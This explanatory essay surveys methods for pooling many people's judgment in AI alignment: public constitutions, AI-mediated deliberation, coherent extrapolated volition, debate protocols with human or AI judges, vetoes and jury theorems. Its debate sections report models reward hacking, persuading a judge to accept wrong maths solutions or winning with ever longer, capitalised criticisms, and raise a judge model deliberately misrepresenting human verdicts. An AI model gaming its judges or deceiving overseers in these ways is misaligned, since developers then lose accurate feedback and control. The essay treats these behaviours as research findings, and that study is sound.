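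Agreement on a principle doesn't settle how to apply it. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models to judges, who must apply general rules to cases that nobody foresaw and choose between interpretations that fit equally well. A million people might agree that an AI system should be careful with medical advice but disagree about whether being careful means telling someone with a headache to go to hospital. If they pool only the principle, how to apply it is left to the model.

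### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Huang and colleagues used Constitutional AI to train what was, to their knowledge, the first language model fine-tuned on principles from the public. They recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, after screening out people unfamiliar with generative AI. The participants used a version of Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's short statements. They generally had to cast at least 30 votes before they could add their own statement. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

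The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and statements they considered irrelevant, which left 275. This took some judgment. For example, they dropped a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model couldn't report anything.

They did not simply keep the most popular statements. An algorithm sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers then scored each statement by its group-aware consensus:

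GAC = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Suppose everyone in the larger group and 65% of the smaller group agree with a statement. About 88% of participants support it, but its score is only 1 × 0.65 = 0.65. A statement that 86% of each group supports is slightly less popular overall but scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.723 so that the public constitution would contain as many separate ideas as Anthropic's own, which had 95. Only the second statement would have qualified.

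The larger group therefore can't simply outvote the smaller one. But the formula protects only groups that the algorithm finds, so a few per cent of participants scattered across both groups could object strongly to a statement and hardly change its score.

Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions to choose one response over another. They trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public's principles and the other using Anthropic's text at the time. About half of the concepts in the two texts overlapped. The public's text put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour instead of prohibiting bad behaviour.

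The two models performed almost identically on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. On harm, the models were 22 points apart on the Elo scale (the rating system used in chess), which means the better one would win about 53% of head-to-head comparisons. But the paper calls this score harmlessness in its text and harmfulness in its table, so it isn't clear which model did better.

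On a test of political opinions, the public model's answers matched those of Americans less well than the other model's did, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often, probably as a result of the public's principles about impartiality. People may want an AI system to behave differently from how they do, so pooling their principles can produce a different system from pooling their opinions.

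The experiment shows that a company can train a usable model on public input. It is weaker evidence about whether the model does what the public asked. Huang and colleagues didn't measure this directly, and *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on designing constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow a specific principle. The researchers also left conflicts between principles to the model, rather than having participants decide how to resolve them.

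### Who writes the companies' constitutions

Staff at the leading companies write the constitutions used for their own products. Anthropic published its current one in January 2026, and *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) calls it a crucial part of training that directly shapes how Claude models behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five named people as authors, along with several Claude models and many other contributors, and thanks colleagues and external reviewers. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) counted fifteen outside names in the acknowledgements, two of them Catholic clergy. Outside reviewers can catch mistakes and raise objections, but commenting on the text doesn't give them a vote on it.

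OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution is the Model Spec. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes, dozens of people have contributed text, and a broad set of internal stakeholders approves the final version. Public feedback is one of several inputs. Its authors are mainly OpenAI employees, so the Model Spec mostly pools the judgment of people at one company.

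Both companies have also consulted the public. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer asked users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears. Such interviews can inform whoever writes a constitution, but they don't by themselves give the people interviewed any control over it.

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their rankings. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

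The 80% figure is hard to interpret as a measure of support for the document. The AI ranker had already been trained on human preference data, so its rankings might have matched people's partly because of that training.

To turn the disagreements into proposed changes, OpenAI tried both an automated method and a researcher who read the responses as a whole. Only the researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want the system to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. Internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. They had some reason to be selective, since participants judged one conversation at a time and had little chance to consider risks such as mass political manipulation. But OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants, and it says that public input is less likely to change the rules with the highest authority.

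More recent work tries to make better use of people's reasons. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how votes alone can lead to the wrong principle. A user writes a nonsense sentence, and a rater prefers the longer of two polite replies because the shorter one sounds dismissive to them. An observer who saw only the vote might conclude that people like detail.

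Their method starts from the reasons people give for choosing one answer over another and from general statements about how AI should behave. A language model rewrites these as principles, an algorithm groups similar ones, and the language model summarises each group. The program then keeps the highest-scoring summaries. People comparing ordinary answers mostly commented on whether the answers were direct, whereas people making general statements more often raised safety and fairness. Rare dangers seldom come up in everyday conversations, so a constitution based only on reactions to those conversations may leave the dangers out.

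Survey participants strongly preferred the resulting constitution to one that a program had inferred from votes alone. The two constitutions made little difference to benchmark scores when Bell and colleagues trained models on them. Because a language model does the rewriting and summarising, its consistent mistakes could end up in the constitution as if the public had asked for them.

### Statements that an AI system drafts for a group

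Voting on existing statements can find agreement only if someone has already put it into words. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities described an AI mediator that writes new statements. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

Small groups in the United Kingdom discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age. Each person first wrote a private opinion. One language model drafted a range of statements that might express the group's view, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The members then wrote criticisms of the leading statements, which the system used to produce a revised version.

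The experiments had 5,734 participants in total. Participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the discussion. The results held up in a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample of the British population.

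The preference for the AI mediator was modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants the researchers had assigned to the role. The more interesting result for pooling is that the revised statements gave real weight to the minority's criticisms while respecting the majority's position. In the medical example, a pharmacist could write that the three drugs together may damage the kidneys, and the next draft could include her warning, whereas an average would hide it.

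But a group can agree and still be wrong. If every member has learned from the same mistaken guideline, the mediator will probably help them express the mistake clearly. The experiments were also about political questions, not training AI systems. To use the method for alignment, developers would still have to turn the agreed statements into principles or scores.

### What people would want on reflection

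All of these methods pool what people currently think, including things they would take back if they knew more. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) instead proposed pooling what people would want on reflection. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but not his volition, because he wants the diamond.

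Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to everyone. An advanced AI system would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". This last condition sets CEV apart from Christiano's virtual human, who starts alone. Yudkowsky did not want to extrapolate who someone would become in a padded cell, because people improve partly through contact with one another.

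The system would act only where the extrapolated wishes cohere. Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many people's extrapolated volitions, without strong disagreement on the other side. He uses three terms to describe how much a person's volition should count:

- *Spread* is how unpredictable the volition is.
- *Muddle* is how far it contradicts itself.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain to the person today.

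Unlike a majority vote, coherence depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference of 60%. This could also give a lot of power to a minority that strongly wants others to suffer. An AI system should need much less agreement to stop a plan than to steer the world towards one particular outcome. If people's distant future selves would be horrified by a plan, that may be reason enough to stop it.

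Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, explains how a system should handle wishes that don't cohere. Nearly everyone might agree that they don't want an AI system to kill them but disagree about pizza toppings, so the system should protect people's lives and leave the toppings alone. In the medical case, people might agree on reflection that a system should never hide a dangerous drug interaction but still disagree about how many unnecessary hospital trips are acceptable to catch one stroke. CEV might then leave that choice to each patient.

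Nobody has a procedure for measuring coherence. The 2004 essay has no formula for comparing the strength of one person's wish with another's. Partway through the essay, Yudkowsky decided that his rules about how much agreement the system needs might make the programmers' initial choices too hard to undo, so he demoted the rules to features that people might want later.

He also meant CEV to be a starting point, not a permanent government. Its first task would be to work out what process humanity would want to replace it, and that process might not extrapolate anyone. He therefore preferred a collective result to a separate one for each person. A collective process could later choose to let everyone go their own way, but he thought that separate processes could never jointly rewrite the rules for how they interact. Arbital adds that CEV is far too difficult a goal for anyone's first advanced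 AI system.

### Why include everyone

Yudkowsky's argument for including everyone starts with the programmers, who he says are ordinary people and don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else. If somebody wants the AI system to favour them, he asks what general rule they would recommend without naming themselves. Someone who wants to own the world can't recommend that the AI obey whoever wants to own the world, because that rule would equally favour a rival.

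Yudkowsky extends this with a thought experiment in which al-Qaeda programmers, who are unusually careful and afraid of making a moral mistake, imagine advising an atheist American who is building the same kind of system. The American would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an, so they need advice that could correct even a fundamental error and that he would want them to follow too. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell the American not to rely on his present views and to include the whole world in the extrapolation, because they couldn't persuade him to include only Islam, and Yudkowsky follows this advice himself.

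Arbital describes extrapolating everyone's volition as a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. Suppose Alice wants an AI system to follow her own extrapolated volition and Bob wants it to follow his. To win Carol's support, Alice has to convince her that Alice's volition is more likely than Bob's to agree with Carol's. It is simpler for all three to agree to extrapolate everyone's. They can do this even if they expect different answers, just as two scientists with different estimates of an electron's mass can agree on an experiment to measure it. Agreement is also easier because nobody knows the result yet.

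People who expect a rival's AI system to take their wishes into account have less reason to race to build their own first or to sabotage the rival's. If this argument is right, pooling improves safety whether or not the extrapolated majority is especially wise.

One commenter on the Arbital page doubted that equal weight for every living person is such an obvious choice. Others might propose counting all creatures that a system could plausibly extrapolate, counting all humans who have ever lived, or weighting people by their current influence. If the purpose is to prevent conflict, it would be natural to give each person just enough influence that they have no reason to defect. Equal weight would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, who are among the people best able to disrupt the plan.

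Many people care about what happens in the world as a whole, and those preferences conflict however rich everyone becomes. A defender could reply that advanced AI will create so much wealth that nobody will need to fight over shares, but the commenter accepts this only for people who mainly want happy, normal lives.

Arbital defends starting with living people on the grounds that they can protest or withdraw their support, while the dead and hypothetical beings can't. If the extrapolated living think that others should count, they can include them later. But the power to withdraw support doesn't justify equal weights, since an investor can withdraw far more than a farm worker can. It also doesn't justify including young children or isolated tribes that have never heard of AI. Arbital includes them mostly because it would be unfair to ignore powerless people who will have to live in the resulting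 world. The case for including everyone equally therefore depends on a commitment to fairness as well as mutual distrust.

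## The case for combining the two: debate, expert drafting and vetoes

Everyone can have a say without taking part in every step. As UK AISI points out, human judgment enters at every stage of alignment training, from curating data to auditing the finished system, and developers can draw on different people for each. A hospital could ask the public how many unnecessary emergency visits are worth one stroke caught in time, ask pharmacists which drugs are dangerous together, and leave one doctor to apply both answers to a particular patient. The ten-person safety team that writes a manual for a single operator already combines the two approaches in this way.

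In principle, a mixed scheme can use many people where an individual's errors would do the most damage and one person where speed or consistency matters more. But a mistake at any step can spoil the result.

### How debate works

Debate is the best-developed scheme that can use either one judge or many. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that AI systems should learn by arguing with each other in front of a human:

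1. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, see the same question.
2. Each of them gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true, useful information.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, and training strengthens whatever helped the winner.

After training, the developers can drop the argument and use only the opening answer.

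One reply tells the patient she can add ibuprofen to her ramipril and furosemide. In HCH, the doctor caught this mistake only because one copy thought to ask about all three drugs together. In a debate, Bob has an incentive to look for such mistakes. Alice says the reply is safe, and Bob objects that the three drugs together can cause sudden kidney damage. If Alice answers that the third page warns about this, Bob can quote the warning and point out that it concerns a different painkiller. The doctor then has to read one sentence instead of four pages.

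HCH explores many branches of a problem, but a debate follows only one. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where the best first move depends on an enormous tree of possible games. An amateur can't search that tree, but can watch two strong players play one game and see who wins.

They also show how a debate can settle a question far too long for the judge to work through. They use the example of counting prime numbers, but the method would work equally well on hospital records. Suppose Alice says that 37 of 1,024 patients had kidney damage, and Bob thinks this is wrong. Alice has to give separate counts for the first 512 records and the last 512. If the total is wrong and the two counts add up to it, at least one of them is wrong too. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice has to split it again. After ten rounds they disagree about a single record, which the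 doctor can read.

Irving and colleagues make this more general with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. Let H stand for a judge with limited time, and let H = 1 mean that the judge accepts an answer. A judge who sees only an answer x to a question q can settle whether there is an x that H accepts. With a critic who may raise any objection y, the condition becomes

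∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, there is an answer the judge will accept whatever the critic says. Each further statement adds another layer to this condition. If both sides play perfectly and have enough rounds, a judge with only modest computing power could settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Irving and colleagues don't expect real AI systems to get that far.

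The proposal depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". At least one type of exception is known, the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither AI system can find with a realistic amount of computation. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, explain that a dishonest debater could use such arguments to force a draw. They hope to prevent this with a newer protocol in which Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. The protocol should make obfuscated arguments a losing strategy, but it gives useful answers only where small changes in Bob's estimates don't change the outcome.

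### Who sits in the judge's seat

Whether debate pools people's judgment depends on who judges it. Developers are scaling up one person's judgment if the doctor judges every debate, and pooling many people's if 25 doctors and patients vote on each one. Alice and Bob don't count as a panel, because they supply arguments and have no vote.

The choice of judge matters a great deal because debate can amplify a judge's faults as well as their abilities. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell suspect that honest arguments win only when judges are above some threshold, where they change their minds once someone points out their biases. Judges below it would reward arguments that reinforce their biases, and the AI systems would learn to supply them. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges", by analogy with superforecasters, amateurs who predict world events unusually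 well year after year and do even better in teams. They didn't know whether judges would also do better in teams. Majority voting improves judgment when individual judges are right slightly more often than not, but makes it worse when they are wrong slightly more often than not.

Nobody has time to read every debate in a large training run, so a model usually has to replace the human judge. In the 2018 proposal, the developers train this model to predict human verdicts. It needn't be as capable as Alice and Bob if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

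Buhl and colleagues call the model S and the human judgment it imitates H. They allow H to be an average or a sample of several people's judgments, so developers can train S on verdicts from one person or many. The developers then have to defend two claims: that H isn't too far from the truth, and that S isn't too far from H. Adding more people might help with the first claim, but not with the second if, for example, S deliberately misrepresents what people would say. Buhl and colleagues also limit their argument to AI research tasks and exclude questions that involve value judgments, so they don't need to say whose values H should express.

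### Training with an AI judge

Developers can also use an ordinary language model as the judge, without collecting human verdicts on debates. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), tested this on competition-style mathematics problems. They trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family, with the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, Alice submitted a solution and the judge decided whether it was correct. In the debate version, Bob criticised the solution first. In both these versions, the researchers used the known correct answers only to measure the results.

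Without Bob, Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell, because she was learning to persuade the judge to accept wrong solutions. With Bob, her accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% rather than 72.6%, and stayed near that peak. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

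Kenton and colleagues asked the judge model about each debate eight times and averaged the verdicts. This is like asking one person the same question repeatedly, so the judge's consistent weaknesses remain. In early runs, Bob exploited one of them by writing longer and longer criticisms, and soon won almost every debate. The researchers had to limit the criticisms to 150 words, which may also have kept Bob from explaining subtle mistakes. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, say that even with the limit, Bob used bold type, capital letters and warnings of catastrophic flaws.

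They see a different role for people in this kind of training, in which people would design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules, while an AI system judges individual cases. A small team's judgment then shapes the whole process, and the team has to notice the AI judge's consistent mistakes from outside.

### Random and systematic error in the judge

The UK AI Security Institute describes a human judge mathematically as an oracle, something that a protocol can put questions to without knowing how it works inside:

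H: X → ΔY

X is the set of possible questions, Y is the set of possible answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over those answers. Asking H a question draws one answer at random from a distribution, so asking the same question again can give a different answer.

Suppose a reply is safe, and the doctor would say so 70% of the time. The majority of 25 answers from her would then be right about 98% of the time. But if she would call the reply safe only 30% of the time, the majority would be right about 2% of the time. Repeated sampling reveals which answer H tends to give, whether or not that answer is true.

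Whether an error counts as random depends on who H is. A single doctor's personal errors persist across samples, but they average out if H draws a different doctor from a panel each time. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones. Getting around a systematic error requires asking a different question or no longer relying on the answer.

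### Letting a debater overwrite some of the answers

Researchers at the institute have proposed a repair for cases where the judge is systematically wrong about some questions and nobody knows which. They assume that these questions are rare:

Pr(H is wrong about x) ≤ ε, where x is a question drawn from a distribution μ.

Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute it. Bob also chooses a rule that marks some questions as unreliable. If the debate puts a marked question to the human, Bob may replace the human's answer with any other. Marked questions may make up at most a fraction ε of all questions, again measured by μ.

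If ε is 1%, for example, Bob can simulate the most damaging set of mistakes the doctor could make under the assumption. Suppose Alice's whole case for sending the medical reply rests on one answer about a rare combination of drugs. Bob marks that question, reverses the answer and wins. To beat him, Alice needs a case that holds up even if any 1% of the doctor's answers are wrong. If both AI systems had unlimited computing power, she could win exactly when such a case exists. When she loses, her statement may still be true, so this protection also stops some safe replies from reaching the patient.

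This would be harder with realistic AI systems, partly because Bob can't write out a rule that covers every possible question. The researchers suggest saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Cliff can then say whether to reject each question, and is reset every time. Testing him on a sample of questions can make sure that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff would have to work out in advance which of the doctor's answers might cause trouble.

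Choosing the distribution μ is a more basic difficulty. It could cover the questions people normally face or the questions trained debaters put to the judge, and the two may be completely different. The doctor might get only 1% of ordinary medical questions wrong, all of them about unusual combinations of drugs. If half of all debates ended with one of the questions she gets wrong, she would be wrong in half of the debates.

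If the developers measured ε on ordinary questions, Bob could mark all the unusual combinations, and Alice would lose many debates she should win. One commenter suspected that this problem is general, because the answers relevant to any particular hard question are a tiny fraction of all possible answers. Measuring ε on the questions that debates reach would avoid the problem. But the developers would then have to assume that the doctor is right about 99% of those questions, and her record on everyday questions can't justify that assumption.

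Another commenter asked how an experiment could measure ε on questions that have no known answers. One reply was to put more resources into a sample of the questions, for instance by giving them to a team with more expertise and more time. If the team disagreed with the doctor on 3 of 200 questions, that would suggest an ε of about 1.5%. In effect, this uses pooling to check one person, but it misses every mistake the team shares with her.

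The other reply was that the developers could raise ε until the debates stopped making progress and then lower it slightly. This finds the largest error rate that a useful system can tolerate, but the doctor's real error rate could be higher.

### People and AI systems as judges

Experiments can measure judges' errors directly when the researchers know the answers. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reported that debate helped judges who couldn't see a story that the debaters could read, and that people judged better than language models. Kenton and colleagues describe the results as more mixed when no text is hidden from the judges.

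A newer experiment by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compares single judges with groups. The researchers recruited 507 people online and asked them about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. For each topic, they wrote ten pairs of statements, each pair with one true and one false. Each person chose a statement, read a debate and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic. In a comparison condition called consultancy, the judge questioned a single AI system that argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

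| Who decides | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, after consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Individuals, after debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups by majority vote, after debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Groups by confidence-weighted vote, after debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements after debate are statistically significant. The groups in the last two rows improved by nearly 20 points, but most of that improvement came from the debate rather than from pooling. Carro and colleagues calculated the votes afterwards from individual answers. In a combined sample of people who had read debates, individuals were right 61.3% of the time. A majority vote added about one point to that figure, and a weighted vote added about four.

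AISI lists weighting by confidence among its ideas for improving human supervision, and the experiment gives some support for it. People who reported at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, although only 27.6% of judgments were that confident. In one condition, groups of two to four people discussed the question for a few minutes after reading the debate, but their accuracy didn't improve, going from 63.0% to 62.2%.

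Results were worse when language models judged. With no beliefs planted in advance, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% after reading debates, a drop just short of statistical significance, while GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not too much weaker. This would fit with a finding they cite from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

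Carro and colleagues also set up panels of AI judges, some of which were told to start from a false belief. Going from three judges to seven made no reliable difference. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, their accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Seven judges drawn from several models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different personas, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped.

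The copies tended to go along with the majority. In panels of three, a copy that alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a copy that alone was wrong corrected itself only 17.7% of the time. In mixed panels of three, a lone member gave up a right answer 18.7% of the time and corrected a wrong one 25.8% of the time. A panel of copies of one judge may therefore be a poor substitute for a varied one, even when its members can argue with each other.

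The debaters weren't being trained. Alice and Bob's counterparts argued for positions the researchers had assigned, whereas AI systems in training would look for the questions and arguments on which the judge is weakest. No outside experts had checked the statements either. Even a correct verdict may not be enough for safety. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can choose which true evidence to present, and how, in a way that influences the judge's later decisions.

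### One person who can only say stop

A debate judge affects what the AI system learns from every question. Developers could instead give one person the much smaller job of reviewing the result of a pooled process and deciding whether it should go ahead.

Arbital discusses whether programmers should have a veto over coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that an AI act on what everyone would want after ideal reflection. It is hard to say whether they should look at the result before the system acts on it. If the ancient Greeks had built such a system and looked, they might have been horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle, and vetoed the result. If they had refused on principle to look, an unnoticed fault in the program could have destroyed their world.

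The suggested compromise is that a single volunteer looks at the result and sends back a 1 for proceed or a 0 for stop. If the answer is 0, the programmers learn nothing else, which makes it hard for them to adjust the result to their own taste. To keep the volunteer from telling them more, the volunteer might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0.

This person can block an outcome but can't substitute their own, so their quirks do far less harm than they would in HCH. But the protection weakens if the programmers keep revising the system until the reviewer approves. Arbital warns against making a dozen attempts to define extrapolated volition, because the version that passes will probably be the first one whose remaining flaws nobody can see. The result might also contain something that manipulates the reviewer.

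Several people could hold the veto instead. Suppose each reviewer has a 20% chance of missing a disaster and a 10% chance of stopping a good result, and their mistakes are independent. If any one of three reviewers can stop the system, the chance that all three miss a disaster falls to 0.8% (0.2³), but the chance that at least one blocks a good result rises to about 27% (1 − 0.9³). Adding vetoes is therefore safer only if stopping the system is safe, and it helps less if the reviewers tend to miss the same things.

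### A vote by the people who built it

Yudkowsky describes another check on the same proposal, designed for what he calls the "selfish bastards" problem. Suppose 90% of humanity, even after ideal reflection, would choose a world where they have rights themselves but may create artificial people and hurt them. The people funding, building and permitting the AI system belong to the other 10%. The 10% object strongly, which would normally count for a lot, but the 90% enjoy their power so much that they win anyway.

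The usual reasons for sharing control then no longer apply. Being fair to the 90% would mean being unfair to the artificial people. Nor does the project need to keep the 90% on its side, because by assumption they weren't supporting it or even permitting it. Yudkowsky's answer is to give the contributors a limited vote:

1. The system extrapolates what everyone on Earth would want, as if there were no later check.
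2. It extrapolates what the contributors would want, weighted by how much they contributed, and lets them vote yes or no on the first result.
3. If they vote yes, the system acts on the first result.
4. If they vote no, it extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore others' welfare if they had unchecked power.
5. The contributors vote on this second result. If they reject it too, the system shuts down safely and people think again.

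The contributors must decide whether a result is too horrible to allow. The system disregards any hope that voting no will get them something they would like better. Yudkowsky defends the filter in the fourth step as poetic justice, since people who think it acceptable to act without regard for others can hardly complain when others disregard them.

The check conflicts somewhat with his earlier view that programmers don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else. Restricting them to yes or no reduces the conflict, because they can't use the vote to favour themselves directly. But they still have two vetoes nobody else has, and the scenario assumes they are the decent ones. If the contributors were the selfish group, they could block a good result twice and then control what happens next.

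The contributor check also uses the same methods as the process it checks. If the system is wrong about what people in general would want, it may be wrong about the contributors in the same way and record an approval they would never have given. A living reviewer with a stop button doesn't have this weakness, but has to judge the result without the benefit of ideal reflection.

### Dividing the steps between experts and the public

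Both vetoes leave the main work to a pooled process and add a small check at the end. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, consider dividing up the work itself. They split the task of deciding how an AI system should behave into three steps:

1. Identify the reasons that are relevant in a given situation.
2. Decide how strong each reason is.
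3. Combine the reasons into a verdict about what the system may or must do.

Experts and the public can share these steps in several ways. Experts might handle some situations and the public others. For example, pharmacists could settle drug doses, and patients could settle how cautious the system should be about headaches. Or experts might take certain steps in every situation, such as drafting the list of reasons, and let the public weigh them. The two groups can also share a single step. The public could suggest reasons, for example, and experts could then add missing ones or veto some.

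Steingrüber and Baum consider arguments for relying on the public alone and find problems with all of them. One argument is that large groups are more likely to be right. They reply that experts can also take majority votes, and that the argument depends on there being a correct answer, which many supporters of public input doubt. They conclude that neither experts nor the public may be sufficient on their own, at least for some uses of AI, but leave open when and how to combine the two.

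How the work is divided between the public and the experts can matter as much as who takes part. Suppose the public weighs three reasons for or against sending the headache patient to the emergency department, giving +5 to the chance of catching a stroke, −3 to her lost day of work and −4 to the crowded waiting room. The total is −2, so the system advises her to see her family doctor. If the experts veto the crowded waiting room as irrelevant, the total becomes +2 and the system sends her to hospital, even though the public did all of the weighing. Experts have less power when they can only add reasons, because the public can give an added reason zero weight.

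## Do errors cancel when more people judge?

Experts and the public can disagree about how much a crowded waiting room should count without either being wrong, but there is a right answer to whether ibuprofen is dangerous with the patient's other two drugs. On questions like that, the main argument for adding people to a panel is that their mistakes will cancel. The more people tend to be wrong about the same things, the less their mistakes cancel.

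### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic argument for majority voting in 1785. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, lists what it assumes:

- There are two options, and one of them is correct.
- Everybody votes for exactly one option, and the majority wins.
- Every voter has the same chance, p, of being right.
- That chance is above one half.
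- The voters are independent, so one person's mistake makes nobody else's more or less likely.

For an odd number of voters n, the chance that the majority is right is

P(n) = Σ C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n − j), adding up the terms from j = (n + 1)/2 to j = n

Here j is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j people out of n. Under Condorcet's assumptions, P(n) rises and approaches 1 as the group grows.

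With nine judges, at least five have to be right for the majority to be right. If each judge is independently right 70% of the time, the probabilities of exactly five, six, seven, eight and nine correct votes are 0.172, 0.267, 0.267, 0.156 and 0.040, so the majority is right about 90% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 27% of the time, which is worse than any single judge. Majority voting therefore makes a panel more accurate than its members only if they are right more than half the time.

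A good average record doesn't rule this out. Suppose each judge is right 90% of the time on six questions in ten, but only 40% of the time on the other four because something misleads most people. Their average accuracy is still 70%.

| Judges | Each 70% right on every question | Each 40% right on every question | Each 90% right on six questions in ten, 40% on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 70% |
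| 3 | 78% | 35% | 72% |
| 9 | 90% | 27% | 71% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% | 66% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 60% |

In the last column, a panel of three is slightly better than one judge, but every judge added after that makes the panel worse. An infinitely large panel would get every ordinary question right and every misleading one wrong. The judges vote without influencing each other, but their errors still coincide because the same questions mislead them.

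### How many independent judges a panel is worth

To measure how far errors coincide, researchers can mark each judge right or wrong on each question and compare the records. The correlation between two records, φ, is 0 if one judge's errors say nothing about the other's, and 1 if both are wrong on exactly the same questions. The effective number of judges in a panel of k is then

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

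where φ is now the average over all pairs.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each judge's record has variance σ² and the judges are independent, the average of k records has variance σ²/k. Correlation adds a covariance of φσ² for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance becomes σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. The effective number is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance. As k grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/φ. If φ is 0.25, no panel can be equivalent to more than four independent judges.

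Karge calculates the correlation φ between any two voters when voters sometimes follow an "opinion leader". Each voter copies the leader with probability π and otherwise judges alone. If the leader is as accurate as the voters, φ = π².

A guideline that many doctors follow could play this role. Suppose the guideline and each doctor's own judgment are right 70% of the time, and each doctor follows the guideline with probability π. When the guideline is wrong, only doctors who ignore it and judge correctly vote correctly, and in a large panel their share is (1 − π) × 0.7. This is more than half only if π is below about 0.29. If doctors follow the guideline more often than that, even an infinitely large panel is right only when the guideline is, which is 70% of the time.

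The effective number can therefore make a panel look better than it is. If π is 0.3, φ is only 0.09 and the ceiling is about eleven effective judges. Eleven independent judges would have a correct majority 92% of the time, compared with 70% for the endless panel. The formula measures how much the panel's average varies by chance, and the majority can be wrong even when that average hardly varies.

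### Nine AI judges worth about two

Developers often replace human panels with panels of language models, and use models from different companies, hoping they will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether they do, using nine models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

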